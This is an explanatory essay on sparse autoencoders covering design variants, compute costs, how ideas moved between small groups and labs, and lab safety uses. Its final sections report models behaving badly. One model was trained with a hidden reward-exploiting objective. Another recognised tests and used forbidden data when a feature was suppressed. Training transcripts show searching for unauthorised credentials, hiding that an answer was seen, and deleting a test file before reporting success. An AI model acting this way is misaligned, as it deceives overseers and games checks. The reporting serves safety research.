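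$$f = \mathbb{1}\big[W_g(x-b)+b_g > 0\big]\;\odot\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_m(x-b)+b_m\big)$$

The left-hand part is a gate that outputs 1 for each feature it classifies as active and 0 for the others. The right-hand part estimates each feature's strength, and $\odot$ means that the SAE multiplies the two results feature by feature. In the example, the gate could subtract 0.5 from every value, leaving only the two real features above zero. The right-hand part subtracts nothing, so their strengths stay at 2.0 and 1.2. The two parts share most of their weights, which keeps the encoder from doubling in size.

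Training the gate takes some care. Its output jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in its weights usually has no effect, and training by small adjustments gets no guidance. The team therefore applied the L1 penalty to the gate's values before the jump. That alone would push them all to zero, so they added another cost that requires those same values to rebuild the activation reasonably well:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}(f)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(g_i)+\lVert x-\hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(g))\rVert^2$$

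$g$ stands for the gate's values before the jump. These values shrink, but the SAE uses them only to decide which features are on. "Frozen" means that the added loss term cannot change the decoder's directions, so they depend only on the accuracy of the main reconstruction.

On models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active features as ordinary SAEs to reconstruct activations equally well. Each training step took up to 50 percent more compute, so the team compared them with ordinary SAEs that had 50 percent more features. In a blind test with 342 ratings, raters judged gated features slightly more interpretable, but the difference could have been due to chance.

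**JumpReLU.** In July the same laboratory proposed a simpler design. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave every feature its own threshold $\theta_i$. A value $z$ below the threshold becomes zero, and a value above it stays exactly as it is:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=\begin{cases} z & \text{if } z>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer in the example, and unlike TopK it allows the number of active features to vary from token to token. The loss charges a fixed price for each active feature, however strong it is:

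$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\times(\text{number of active features})$$

Leaving out a single feature of true strength $s$ causes an error of $s^2$, and including it adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so it is worth including when $s^2$ is greater than $\lambda$. The best strength is then exactly $s$, because a smaller one would add error without reducing the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, a feature of strength 2 comes out as 2, whereas the L1 penalty would shrink it to 1.5.

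Like the gate, the threshold is difficult to train because moving it slightly almost never changes which features are active on any one activation. But the loss averaged over many activations does change smoothly, because some values always lie close to the threshold. The team estimates this change from the values in a narrow window around $\theta_i$. Training raises the threshold if the features just above it improve the reconstruction by less than $\lambda$ on average, and lowers it if they improve the reconstruction by more.

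On Gemma 2 9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, JumpReLU was more accurate than gating at the same sparsity and at least as accurate as TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the improvement mild. Human raters found the three equally interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK produced more features than gating did that were active on over 10 percent of tokens. Such features tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 percent of all features.

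Shrinkage was only part of the problem with the L1 penalty. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected the strengths of an ordinary SAE without changing its directions, they closed only a small part of the gap with gated SAEs. OpenAI also recalculated strengths and closed only part of the gap with TopK. The penalty seems to make SAEs learn worse directions too, which adjusting the strengths afterward cannot fix.

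TopK has remained in use. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents SAEs for an open model from Meta, took the rule from OpenAI, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses it to avoid shrinkage. In late 2024, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda proposed a variant called BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. This is close to what OpenAI's team had wanted.

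### GPT-4

OpenAI's largest SAE had 16 million learned features. Gao and colleagues trained it on residual stream activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They chose a late layer, but not the last, to find many features that were not just about the next token.

OpenAI's researchers also reduced the number of dead features, which had made up most of Anthropic's largest SAE. In their tests, up to 90 percent of features died without preventive measures. At the start of training, they set each feature's encoder weights to match its decoder direction, so that it would detect the same pattern it helped to rebuild. They also trained dead features to rebuild whatever the live ones had missed, which brought some of them back into use. Only 7 percent of the features in the GPT-4 SAE were dead.

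The team found its own scaling laws. The number of tokens needed to finish training a GPT-4 SAE grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65, so an SAE with 16 times as many features would need about six times as many tokens. Each token also takes more computation in a larger SAE, so the total computation would rise almost a hundredfold. SAEs trained on larger language models also needed more features to reach the same accuracy. Both results favour organisations with a lot of computing power.

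To measure how much the SAE missed, the team replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its computing. Predictions improve slowly as computing increases, so this does not mean that GPT-4 lost nine tenths of its abilities, but a laboratory that had used ten times as much computing to get from the weaker model to GPT-4 would consider the decline large. By the older and much more lenient measure, which uses the model with its residual stream switched off as the baseline, the same SAE preserved 98.2 percent of performance.

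The team also found that a large fraction of the features' random activations were not adequately monosemantic, especially in GPT-4. They hoped better methods and even larger SAEs would fix this. They released their code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small (an old open model), and a tool for browsing features, including those of the GPT-4 SAE.

### Gemma Scope

In August 2024, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a set of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of models that anyone could download. These SAEs had over 30 million learned features in total. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, there were more than 2,000 SAEs. They covered every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

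Anthropic and OpenAI had each concentrated on one layer of a large model. Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind wanted researchers to be able to trace a computation from layer to layer, which requires SAEs throughout the model. They wrote that the high cost of a comprehensive set of SAEs limited research outside industry, and they hoped that releasing one would make ambitious safety work easier. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues at Google followed that release with Gemma Scope 2. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as covering the Gemma 3 models and including transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes. DeepMind's interpretability team had already given SAEs a lower priority by the time Gemma Scope 2 came out.

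The 2024 release took more than 20 percent of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, its flagship model of 2020. Saving 8 billion activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes. The whole project filled about 20 pebibytes of disk space, nearly three million times the roughly 8 gigabytes that Conjecture's team had stored for the layer it studied in 2022. An SAE is so small and quick to train that reading its training data can take longer than the calculations, and reading the Gemma activations fast enough for a single SAE required more than a gibibyte per second.

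### What outsiders could still afford

The table compares the largest SAEs in each study with those of 2022 and 2023. The laboratories did not publish costs in dollars, and Anthropic did not give the size of its model.

| Study | Language model | Learned features in the largest SAE | Training activations per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, December 2022 | 31 million parameters | 102,400 | About 15 million stored |
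| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Eight per dimension | 5 to 50 million |
| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | One layer, 512 neurons | 131,072 | About 8 billion |
| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 34 million | Chosen by scaling law |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion |
| Lieberum and colleagues, August 2024 | Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters | About 1 million | 4 to 16 billion |

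OpenAI's run on GPT-4 used at least 800 times as many activations as any SAE in the September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The cloud company CoreWeave provided computing for their project through EleutherAI. Two grant-makers, the Long Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, each supported one of the researchers, and the MATS programme helped Cunningham.

A group like this could still train a single SAE for an open model. On eight of Google's older TPU chips, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with about 131,000 features. At that rate, 8 billion activations take about a day, not counting the time needed to produce and store them. In 2023, Nanda had needed 12 hours on one graphics processor for a smaller SAE. Small groups could not easily train hundreds of SAEs, or any at all on Claude or GPT-4. They could test new designs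 on small models, and once the laboratories released SAEs for open models, they could study those SAEs without training their own.

### Whom the laboratories credited

Anthropic's 2023 paper, by Bricken and colleagues, supplied the method that OpenAI and DeepMind tried to improve. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues took the ordinary SAE in their comparisons from that paper. DeepMind's gated SAE team wrote that its baseline "borrows heavily from" it. But neither laboratory treated Anthropic as the only source of the idea.

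Gao and colleagues name Cunningham's team alongside Anthropic's in their opening sentence. Their related-work section also cites the December 2022 report and the 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues as applications of the method to language models. They mention 2016 work by Gabriel Goh, one of their co-authors. They thank Sharkey, Cunningham, Riggs Smith and several people at Anthropic for discussions.

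In the gating paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues list the December 2022 report and the September 2023 paper among early work on language models, and describe Anthropic's wider analysis as later. Their JumpReLU paper cites all three as the source of recent interest in SAEs. In the main text of *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues credit the "initial work" to Anthropic's team and Cunningham's. Templeton and colleagues cite their own previous paper and work by several other groups as evidence that the method suits language models. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) still cites the December 2022 report.

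A citation in a survey of related work is weak evidence of influence, because researchers are expected to list earlier papers whether or not they relied on them. The evidence is stronger for shrinkage. DeepMind's team credits Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey with raising awareness of the problem in SAEs, and says that discussions of shrinkage inspired the gated design. Both laboratories also discuss a method similar to JumpReLU that Glen Taggart developed separately. Outsiders therefore helped choose a problem that two large laboratories went on to work on. Their help may not have been essential, since statisticians had known since the 1990s that L1 penalties shrink estimates, and the laboratories cite that work too.

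Some of OpenAI's researchers knew about the small groups' work before it was published. In the acknowledgements of their September 2023 paper, Cunningham and colleagues thank Leo Gao for comments on a draft, and Henk Tillman and Jeff Wu for discussing the design of experiments. All three were among the nine people who wrote OpenAI's June 2024 SAE paper. OpenAI's team had therefore seen the method working on Pythia before Anthropic published anything about it, though this doesn't establish when or why OpenAI decided to train SAEs.

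## How people, code and methods passed between small groups and labs

Adam Jermyn of Anthropic, who later rated features blind for *Towards Monosemanticity*, also commented on a draft of the September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both had people who read the small group's results before publication. What readers take from a draft is usually not recorded, so it is harder to trace than jobs, grants and software.

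### Careers

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists where many interpretability researchers worked in January 2025. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives the author lists of Anthropic's two 2025 papers on circuit tracing, a method that follows a model's computation from feature to feature. The table combines these lists with the earlier papers.

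| Person | Early connection with this work | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sharkey | Conjecture, December 2022 | Apollo Research by September 2023, Goodfire by June 2025 |
| Hoagy Cunningham | EleutherAI and MATS, September 2023 | Anthropic by May 2024, co-author of both 2025 papers |
| Leo Gao | Led the Pile, EleutherAI's text collection, in 2020 | OpenAI by May 2023, first author of its SAE paper in 2024 |
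| Arthur Conmy | Advised Cunningham's team in 2023 | Co-author of DeepMind's gating paper, April 2024 |
| Wes Gurnee | Commented on the draft of the September 2023 paper | Co-author of both of Anthropic's 2025 papers |
| Jeff Wu | OpenAI, 2023 | Listed under Anthropic, January 2025 |

Cunningham's move to Anthropic is the obvious example of a laboratory absorbing a small group's work, but Anthropic had already taken up SAEs by then. In September 2023 he still gave EleutherAI and MATS as his affiliations, and Anthropic published its own SAE paper about three weeks later. His hiring suggests that Anthropic valued what he had learned elsewhere. He is one of 27 authors on the first of the circuit-tracing papers, so his authorship does not show how much of the method was his.

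Gao moved before there were any published SAE results on a language model of useful size. He had already influenced the small groups' work through the Pile, a text dataset he helped create. Conjecture trained its language model on the Wikipedia part of the Pile, and Cunningham's team trained its SAEs on a model's activations on text from the same dataset. Two of Gao's co-authors on the Pile, Noa Nabeshima and Conjecture co-founder Sid Black, commented on Conjecture's report. These people had known one another for years, and ideas could easily have passed between them without being cited.

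Conmy provides the best evidence that an outsider changed how a laboratory trained SAEs. After the autumn 2023 papers came out, Sharkey commented that the L1 penalty makes SAEs underestimate feature strengths. Sharkey's collected comments, *All of Lee Sharkey's Comments + Replies*, show that it was Conmy who replied with the example about reconstructing the number 2. Conmy wrote that he had thought L1 penalties were exactly right for sparse reconstruction, and that Sharkey had changed his mind. He was later the second author of DeepMind's April 2024 paper on gating, which set out to remove this error, though DeepMind might have found the problem without Sharkey.

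Sharkey has stayed with small organisations. He co-founded Apollo Research after leaving Conjecture, and was at Goodfire by the time Filan (2025) interviewed him about a different method in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. That method looks for computational mechanisms by splitting up a network's weights, whereas an SAE splits up its activations. When a reader called it the most exciting research in the field since SAEs, Sharkey agreed, provided that it could be made more robust and scaled up. Dan Braun, his co-author on the 2022 report, also went to Apollo and worked on the new method. Beren Millidge, the report's other author, co-founded Zyphra, which trains its own models.

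### Who paid for the early work

Venture capital funded the first report, which Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wrote as employees of Conjecture. The company raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. By its own account, these included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, Patrick and John Collison of the payments company Stripe, Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, and Sam Bankman-Fried. Conjecture did not publish a budget for the SAE project. One reader described its research as a series of roughly two-week sprints. If that is right, three people's work on the December report would have cost a tiny part of the $10 million.

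The September 2023 paper had more sources of funding. The Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce large risks, supported Logan Riggs Smith, and Open Philanthropy supported Robert Huben. AI Safety Support, a charity, funded the MATS programme, which helped Cunningham. Cunningham and colleagues do not give the amounts.

Of this funding, only the OpenAI credits that paid for automated scoring came from a frontier laboratory. Those scores were the paper's main evidence that learned features were easier to interpret than the alternatives, so OpenAI helped a small group test the method about nine months before publishing its own SAE paper.

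The small groups were separate organisations, but they shared backers, and their work was also tied to the wider AI industry. CoreWeave, the cloud company that supplied EleutherAI's computing for the project, had sold access to EleutherAI's language models through a service called GooseAI. Friedman sponsored EleutherAI and invested in Conjecture. For a time Conjecture was also the fiscal sponsor of MATS in London, meaning that it legally held the programme's money.

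### Posting results early

Conjecture described the December report as preliminary and incomplete. Its researchers released the results from artificial data before they understood those from the language model, so that other people could work on the problem in parallel. The company often posted unfinished research like this. It also had an unusually strict policy of keeping potentially dangerous work secret, and it kept the SAE code private even though it published the results.

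In June 2023 two anonymous critics, one of them a technical AI safety researcher, judged most of Conjecture's published research to be low quality. They thought the company posted too readily, and that all its output together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper. Their examples were three things Conjecture's leaders had been excited about in 2022: a theory of language models as simulators, a proposal to study activations by dividing them into geometric regions, and the company's secrecy policy. The critics mentioned SAEs only in passing.

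Conjecture's leaders called the criticism a hit piece, though they agreed that their research output had been weak. One reader objected that a group looking for rare, large successes should expect most of its projects to fail. He also said Conjecture's work on sparse coding had led several independent researchers he knew to change direction. The critics welcomed this example but replied that the resources spent on failed projects should also be counted. Conjecture had a team of more than twenty and $10 million, so they thought it unfair to judge a successful project only against two weeks of work by three people.

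Sharkey later argued that the success of SAEs partly vindicated the policy of posting quickly, but the critics were right that judging the policy also means counting the posts nobody used, so one success can't settle whether it was worthwhile. The success would also have been hard to recognise in June 2023, when the best published evidence from a language model was a set of slides about a model with a width of 16, and Cunningham and Riggs Smith were only beginning to post their replications.

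Posting this report early probably did matter, though. Conjecture shifted from interpretability to building AI systems that imitate human reasoning, and many of its interpretability researchers left. By 2 June 2023, Cunningham and Riggs Smith described all three of the report's authors as former employees. If the team had waited for a convincing result on a language model, it might never have finished the work at Conjecture, and Trenton Bricken could not have read a draft before starting at Anthropic.

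### Code and tools

Cunningham and Riggs Smith reconstructed Conjecture's experiments from the published description, with some help. Sharkey answered their questions, and Pierre Peigné, a MATS participant, gave them some code for generating the artificial data. The September 2023 paper links to code under Cunningham's name.

According to Sharkey, Peigné had also sped up training by setting the SAE's starting weights from a sample of the activations it would have to reconstruct. Each activation should contain only a few true features, so this puts the learned directions closer to useful ones than random numbers would. Anthropic later did something similar when it revived dead features by giving them directions copied from badly reconstructed activations. The resemblance is the only connection between the two methods, and either team could easily have thought of the idea alone.

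Tools built outside the large labs became more useful once researchers wanted to share SAEs instead of each training their own. In early 2024 Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every residual stream layer of GPT-2 small, along with SAELens, a library for training and studying them. Johnny Lin built Neuronpedia, a website where visitors can look up a learned feature and see the passages that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. By January 2025 Bloom was at Decode Research, a nonprofit that develops both SAELens and Neuronpedia.

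Laboratories have used Neuronpedia to present their work. Google DeepMind chose it for the public demonstration of Gemma Scope. In May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracing tools for open models, developed with Decode Research, and Neuronpedia hosted the interface. OpenAI had built its own feature browser. The Google DeepMind and Anthropic releases show that a small organisation contributed to laboratories' public work, but not that laboratories rely on its software to train SAEs on their private models.

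Code has also passed from the large labs to smaller groups. When Goodfire replicated Anthropic's circuit tracing, it wrote its own version of the algorithm that builds the graphs, but displayed the results with visualisation tools that Anthropic had made public.

### Transcoders

Methods also moved in both directions, and the transcoder is the clearest example. It addresses a problem with using SAEs to follow a computation through a layer of neurons (an MLP). Separate SAEs can find features in the layer's input and output, but the computation between them still depends on thousands of neurons. A test on one passage might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether a feature for English surnames activates it in other passages.

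A transcoder replaces the layer with something simpler. It has the same two-part form as an SAE, but it learns to predict the layer's output from its input:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad T(x)=W_d f+b_d$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-T(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction $e_i$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction $d_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer is then

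$$f_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

The strength $f_i$ changes with the text, but the dot product does not. If the dot product is 0.5 for the Polish surname feature, a strength of 4 adds 2 to the later feature's input in any passage. If the dot product is zero for the English surname feature, that feature never contributes directly. Researchers can therefore look for general connections in the weights instead of testing one passage after another.

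Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda presented transcoders at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* and compared them with SAEs. They mixed 50 random features from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and judged each feature without knowing which it came from. They found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, which is too close to favour either method. But 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder features. Anthropic had shown with its scrambled model that such features can be easy to explain without revealing anything the model has learned, so the transcoder's advantage may be larger than the three-feature difference.

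The three researchers also replaced a layer's output with each method's approximation in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With the same number of active features, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs did, and the gap seemed to widen in larger models. The comparison somewhat favoured transcoders, because the team lacked the computing power to tune both methods fully. It chose a learning rate by testing transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs.

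In a harder test, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a transcoder feature represented without reading any text that activated it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, they traced contributions from earlier features that detected a semicolon on the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that, and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the feature marked the semicolon between two academic citations. They then read the passages where it was most active and found that their guess was right.

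They also studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 37. A few transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, while the same number of neurons recovered less. Adding a 24th feature made the result much worse, apparently because it raised the probability of every year about equally. Even without that feature, the transcoder did not fully match the model. The method explains only part of the computation because it takes the model's attention, which moves information between tokens, as given.

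The idea of transcoders had come partly from Anthropic, where Templeton and colleagues had proposed it without exploring it in detail. Another group, Li and colleagues, had done the same. Jacob Dunefsky at Yale and Philippe Chlenski at Columbia, with Neel Nanda as senior co-author, tested transcoders and developed a way to trace circuits. They say a discussion with Joshua Batson of Anthropic inspired them to try the idea. Sharkey was meanwhile working with Chris Mathwin and Dennis Akar on what he describes as a kind of transcoder for attention.

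Anthropic's 2025 papers extended the method to *cross-layer transcoders*. A feature in one of these reads the input to a single layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell}W_d^{\,k\to \ell}f^{\,k}$$

where $f^k$ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer $k$. A piece of information that several layers would otherwise pass along can then appear as one feature. For a given prompt, researchers draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how strongly the active features affect one another and the predicted token. Because the transcoder is imperfect, the graph also has nodes for the errors it leaves.

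Templeton and Batson both co-wrote these papers. The idea of transcoders had therefore gone from Anthropic to two university researchers and back to some of the people who had suggested it. The published test probably gave Anthropic more confidence in transcoders, but the laboratory did not need outsiders to come up with them.

The cross-layer version is also harder for a small group to train. Goodfire trained one for GPT-2 small with 49,152 features in each of the model's 12 layers. A feature in the first layer has 12 output directions and a feature in the last layer has only one, so there are 78 sets of decoder weights instead of 12. Together they contain about 2.9 billion weights, more than 20 times as many as GPT-2 small itself. Goodfire could do this for a small, old model, but the number of weights rises steeply for models with more layers.

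Goodfire tried its transcoder on the same task about years, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Goodfire found features that respond to large numbers and make later years more likely. Some behaved differently from the neurons that earlier researchers had found. For example, one promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Goodfire selected its examples by hand and built the graph from a single prompt. The results support Anthropic's claim that the method can find relevant features, but don't establish whether it describes the computation the model performs.

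### Work supervised by laboratory staff

Transcoders came from Dunefsky and Chlenski, who worked at universities, and Nanda, who belonged to Google DeepMind's interpretability team and had earlier published with Anthropic's. Dunefsky and Chlenski's funding came from outside the laboratories. AI Safety Support paid both of them, the Long Term Future Fund gave Dunefsky a further grant, and Chlenski had a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. Yale provided the computing. But if a laboratory researcher helps to choose and direct a project, its later use by laboratories is weaker evidence that outsiders influenced them.

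Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask developed BatchTopK, a method OpenAI's team had wanted, at MATS with Nanda as their mentor.

*Matryoshka SAEs*, named after Russian nesting dolls, have a more mixed origin. They address a problem with large SAEs, which can break a general feature into many narrow ones. Training requires the first few features to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on:

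$$\sum_{m\in M}\lVert x-\hat{x}_{1:m}\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and $M$ is a list of sizes, such as 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. The first 1,000 features have to reconstruct the input without the others, which encourages them to represent general properties. Later features can add detail without replacing them.

Nabeshima, who had commented on Conjecture's report two years earlier, published the idea of Matryoshka SAEs in December 2024. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda published a version at about the same time, and Nabeshima joined Bussmann and Nanda on a paper in 2025. Google DeepMind then used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2. Nabeshima's version is good evidence that someone outside the labs could still invent a useful kind of SAE in late 2024. It is less clear that it changed DeepMind's plans, since a member of DeepMind's team was already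 working on the same idea.

A project done through MATS is not necessarily a lab's work. Cunningham also took part in the programme, but Sharkey, who supervised the September 2023 paper, was at Apollo Research. That paper is therefore much better evidence of what small groups could do on their own than the later methods developed under Nanda's supervision, although labs adopted some of those methods more directly.

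## How laboratories use sparse autoencoders in safety work

A laboratory can study a method without using it to make decisions about its models, so evidence that laboratories rely on SAEs has to come from accounts of how they train and test their own models. The most useful accounts are *system cards*, the reports that laboratories publish with new models to describe their tests. Anthropic's cards for 2025 and 2026 describe work with SAEs at length, including some of what the SAEs missed.

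### A model with a hidden objective

In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers deliberately corrupted a model and asked teams to work out what was wrong with it. Companies train chatbots partly with a *reward model*, a separate network that scores responses in place of a human rater. Reward models make mistakes, and the corrupted model's hidden objective was to exploit those mistakes.

Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 this objective in two stages. They first trained it on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an investigator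 has to discover that the model knows about the errors of reward models and is exploiting them. Noticing an odd behavior, such as adding chocolate to an omelette, is not enough.

Some interpretability tools helped investigators win, but Anthropic explains in a post about later work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that these tools worked by leading investigators to the training data behind the odd behaviour.

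Trenton Bricken, who had first implemented SAEs at Anthropic, and his colleagues later gave the task to AI agents. According to the summary in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the corrupted model, including the invented documents, but failed with one whose training data left those documents out.

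This suggests that the SAE may have been an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. An SAE may also learn a concept only if the concept appears often and directly in its own training data. Either would be a problem in a real audit. A model that has picked up a bad objective by accident might have inferred it from many documents, none of which states it. The SAE might then have no feature for the objective, and a search would find nothing.

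### Claude Sonnet 4.5

SAEs had a more practical role in Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. As training went on, the model said more and more often during tests that it was being tested, and it rarely misbehaved when it said this. If it could also recognise a test without mentioning it, the tests would make it look safer than it was.

Anthropic's researchers used an SAE to see what training had changed inside the model. They trained the SAE on the middle layer of a version saved during the last stage of training and checked that it worked about equally well on other versions. They then compared how active each feature was in an early version and in the final one.

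Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* shows that, on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the features that had grown most were related to fake content. One responded to false statements and invented terms, one to fiction, and one to text that seemed machine-generated. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents. For one set of tests, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase there.

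They then pushed the model's activations away from ten features of this kind, one at a time. They did the same with four directions found more simply, by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting one, such as prompts describing a test and a conversation. Without these changes, the model had misbehaved on none of 100 tempting prompts and had remarked on the test in over 80 percent of them. All fourteen changes made such remarks less common, and some also made the model misbehave, on up to 8 or 9 percent of the prompts. Suppressing ten random features reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour, so the result was probably not just due to disturbing the model.

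In one scenario, the model had to build a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally refused to use the data, but when the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

The size of the effect depended on the test. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in a set of scenarios about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in a set about financial crimes. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved on about 11 percent of the original 100 prompts without any interference, more than Sonnet 4.5 did under the most damaging change. The features also predicted the model's natural behaviour poorly. Among responses that did not mention a test, their activity separated good conduct from bad only slightly better than chance.

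Recognising tests seems to explain part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but not most of it. SAEs were most useful for noticing what had changed during training, because the researchers did not have to decide in advance what to look for. Once they suspected that the model recognised tests, they could also find directions that worked by the simpler method of contrasting prompts.

These findings made Anthropic less confident in its own tests, and it called for more realistic ones. It still released Sonnet 4.5, which it judged was very likely one of the most trustworthy models anyone had released. It also recommended that examining a model's internals become a standard part of safety testing before release.

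### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

In 2026 Anthropic used SAEs to look for problems while it was still training a model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model's system card, Anthropic describes the procedure, which it had not previously applied at this scale:

1. Choose a list of worrying concepts, such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), and find SAE features that match them.
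2. At intervals, sample transcripts of the model's work in training and record the highest activity of each feature in each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if that figure would be in the top 1 percent of a reference set.
4. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and discard groups where the feature was active for a dull reason, such as the model writing a story about deception.
5. Read the most worrying groups by hand.

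In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them because of a bug. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The solution was valid, but rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong might teach it to ignore other restrictions.

Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found through this monitoring, so SAE features affected how it trained a frontier model. But Anthropic never used the features' activity directly as a training signal. That seems wise, because a model rewarded for keeping a deception feature inactive might learn to deceive in a way that the SAE doesn't detect.

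The features were harder to interpret than their names suggest. In one session, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Strongly amplifying this feature made the model stop and refuse rather than search more. Suppressing it also reduced the searching, apparently because searching no longer arose as an option. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the action and its bad connotations, so weak activation can raise the action as an option, while strong activation triggers a refusal. If that is right, an active feature shows what the model is dealing with, but not whether the feature is making the action more or less likely.

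Features could still help reconstruct what had happened. In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer anyway. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active as the model widened its margin of error to hide that it had seen the answer.

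The model was told not to modify any test files, but it deleted one that its changes had broken, then reported success. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules was active. But the SAE had gaps. Anthropic also used a newer tool that describes activations in words, and on about a tenth of the tokens its descriptions mentioned how someone would grade the work. The model had written nothing about grading, and no SAE feature indicated it. Anthropic suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

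Anthropic repeated the monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7, whose system card refers to the one for Mythos Preview. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. This finding may not have come from SAEs, since Anthropic used contrasting prompts and the newer tool to measure the same ability in Mythos Preview.

### Research and tools at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

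OpenAI has used SAEs to study *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), its researchers compared a model's SAE features before and after such training. They found features that seemed to represent types of character, and steering with a single one could cause or suppress the bad behaviour.

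*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists this study among several that reached similar conclusions by different routes. It also raises the objection that a direction found by examining an already misaligned model may only describe what went wrong. The researchers therefore extracted their own persona directions before training any misaligned model. OpenAI's steering results partly answer the objection because they show that the features affect behaviour.

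It would make sense for a laboratory to check a feature that controls general misbehaviour before releasing a model. OpenAI's study shows that its researchers could do this, but not that OpenAI does it routinely.

Google DeepMind's main contribution in this period was Gemma Scope 2, which it released in December 2025 as a set of tools for others to use. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release has SAEs for every layer of every Gemma 3 model up to 27 billion parameters. Each SAE for a basic model has a counterpart for the chat version. The first Gemma Scope focused less on chat models, which are the ones people use and whose behaviour matters most for safety. The release also includes *crosscoders*, which learn one set of features for several layers.

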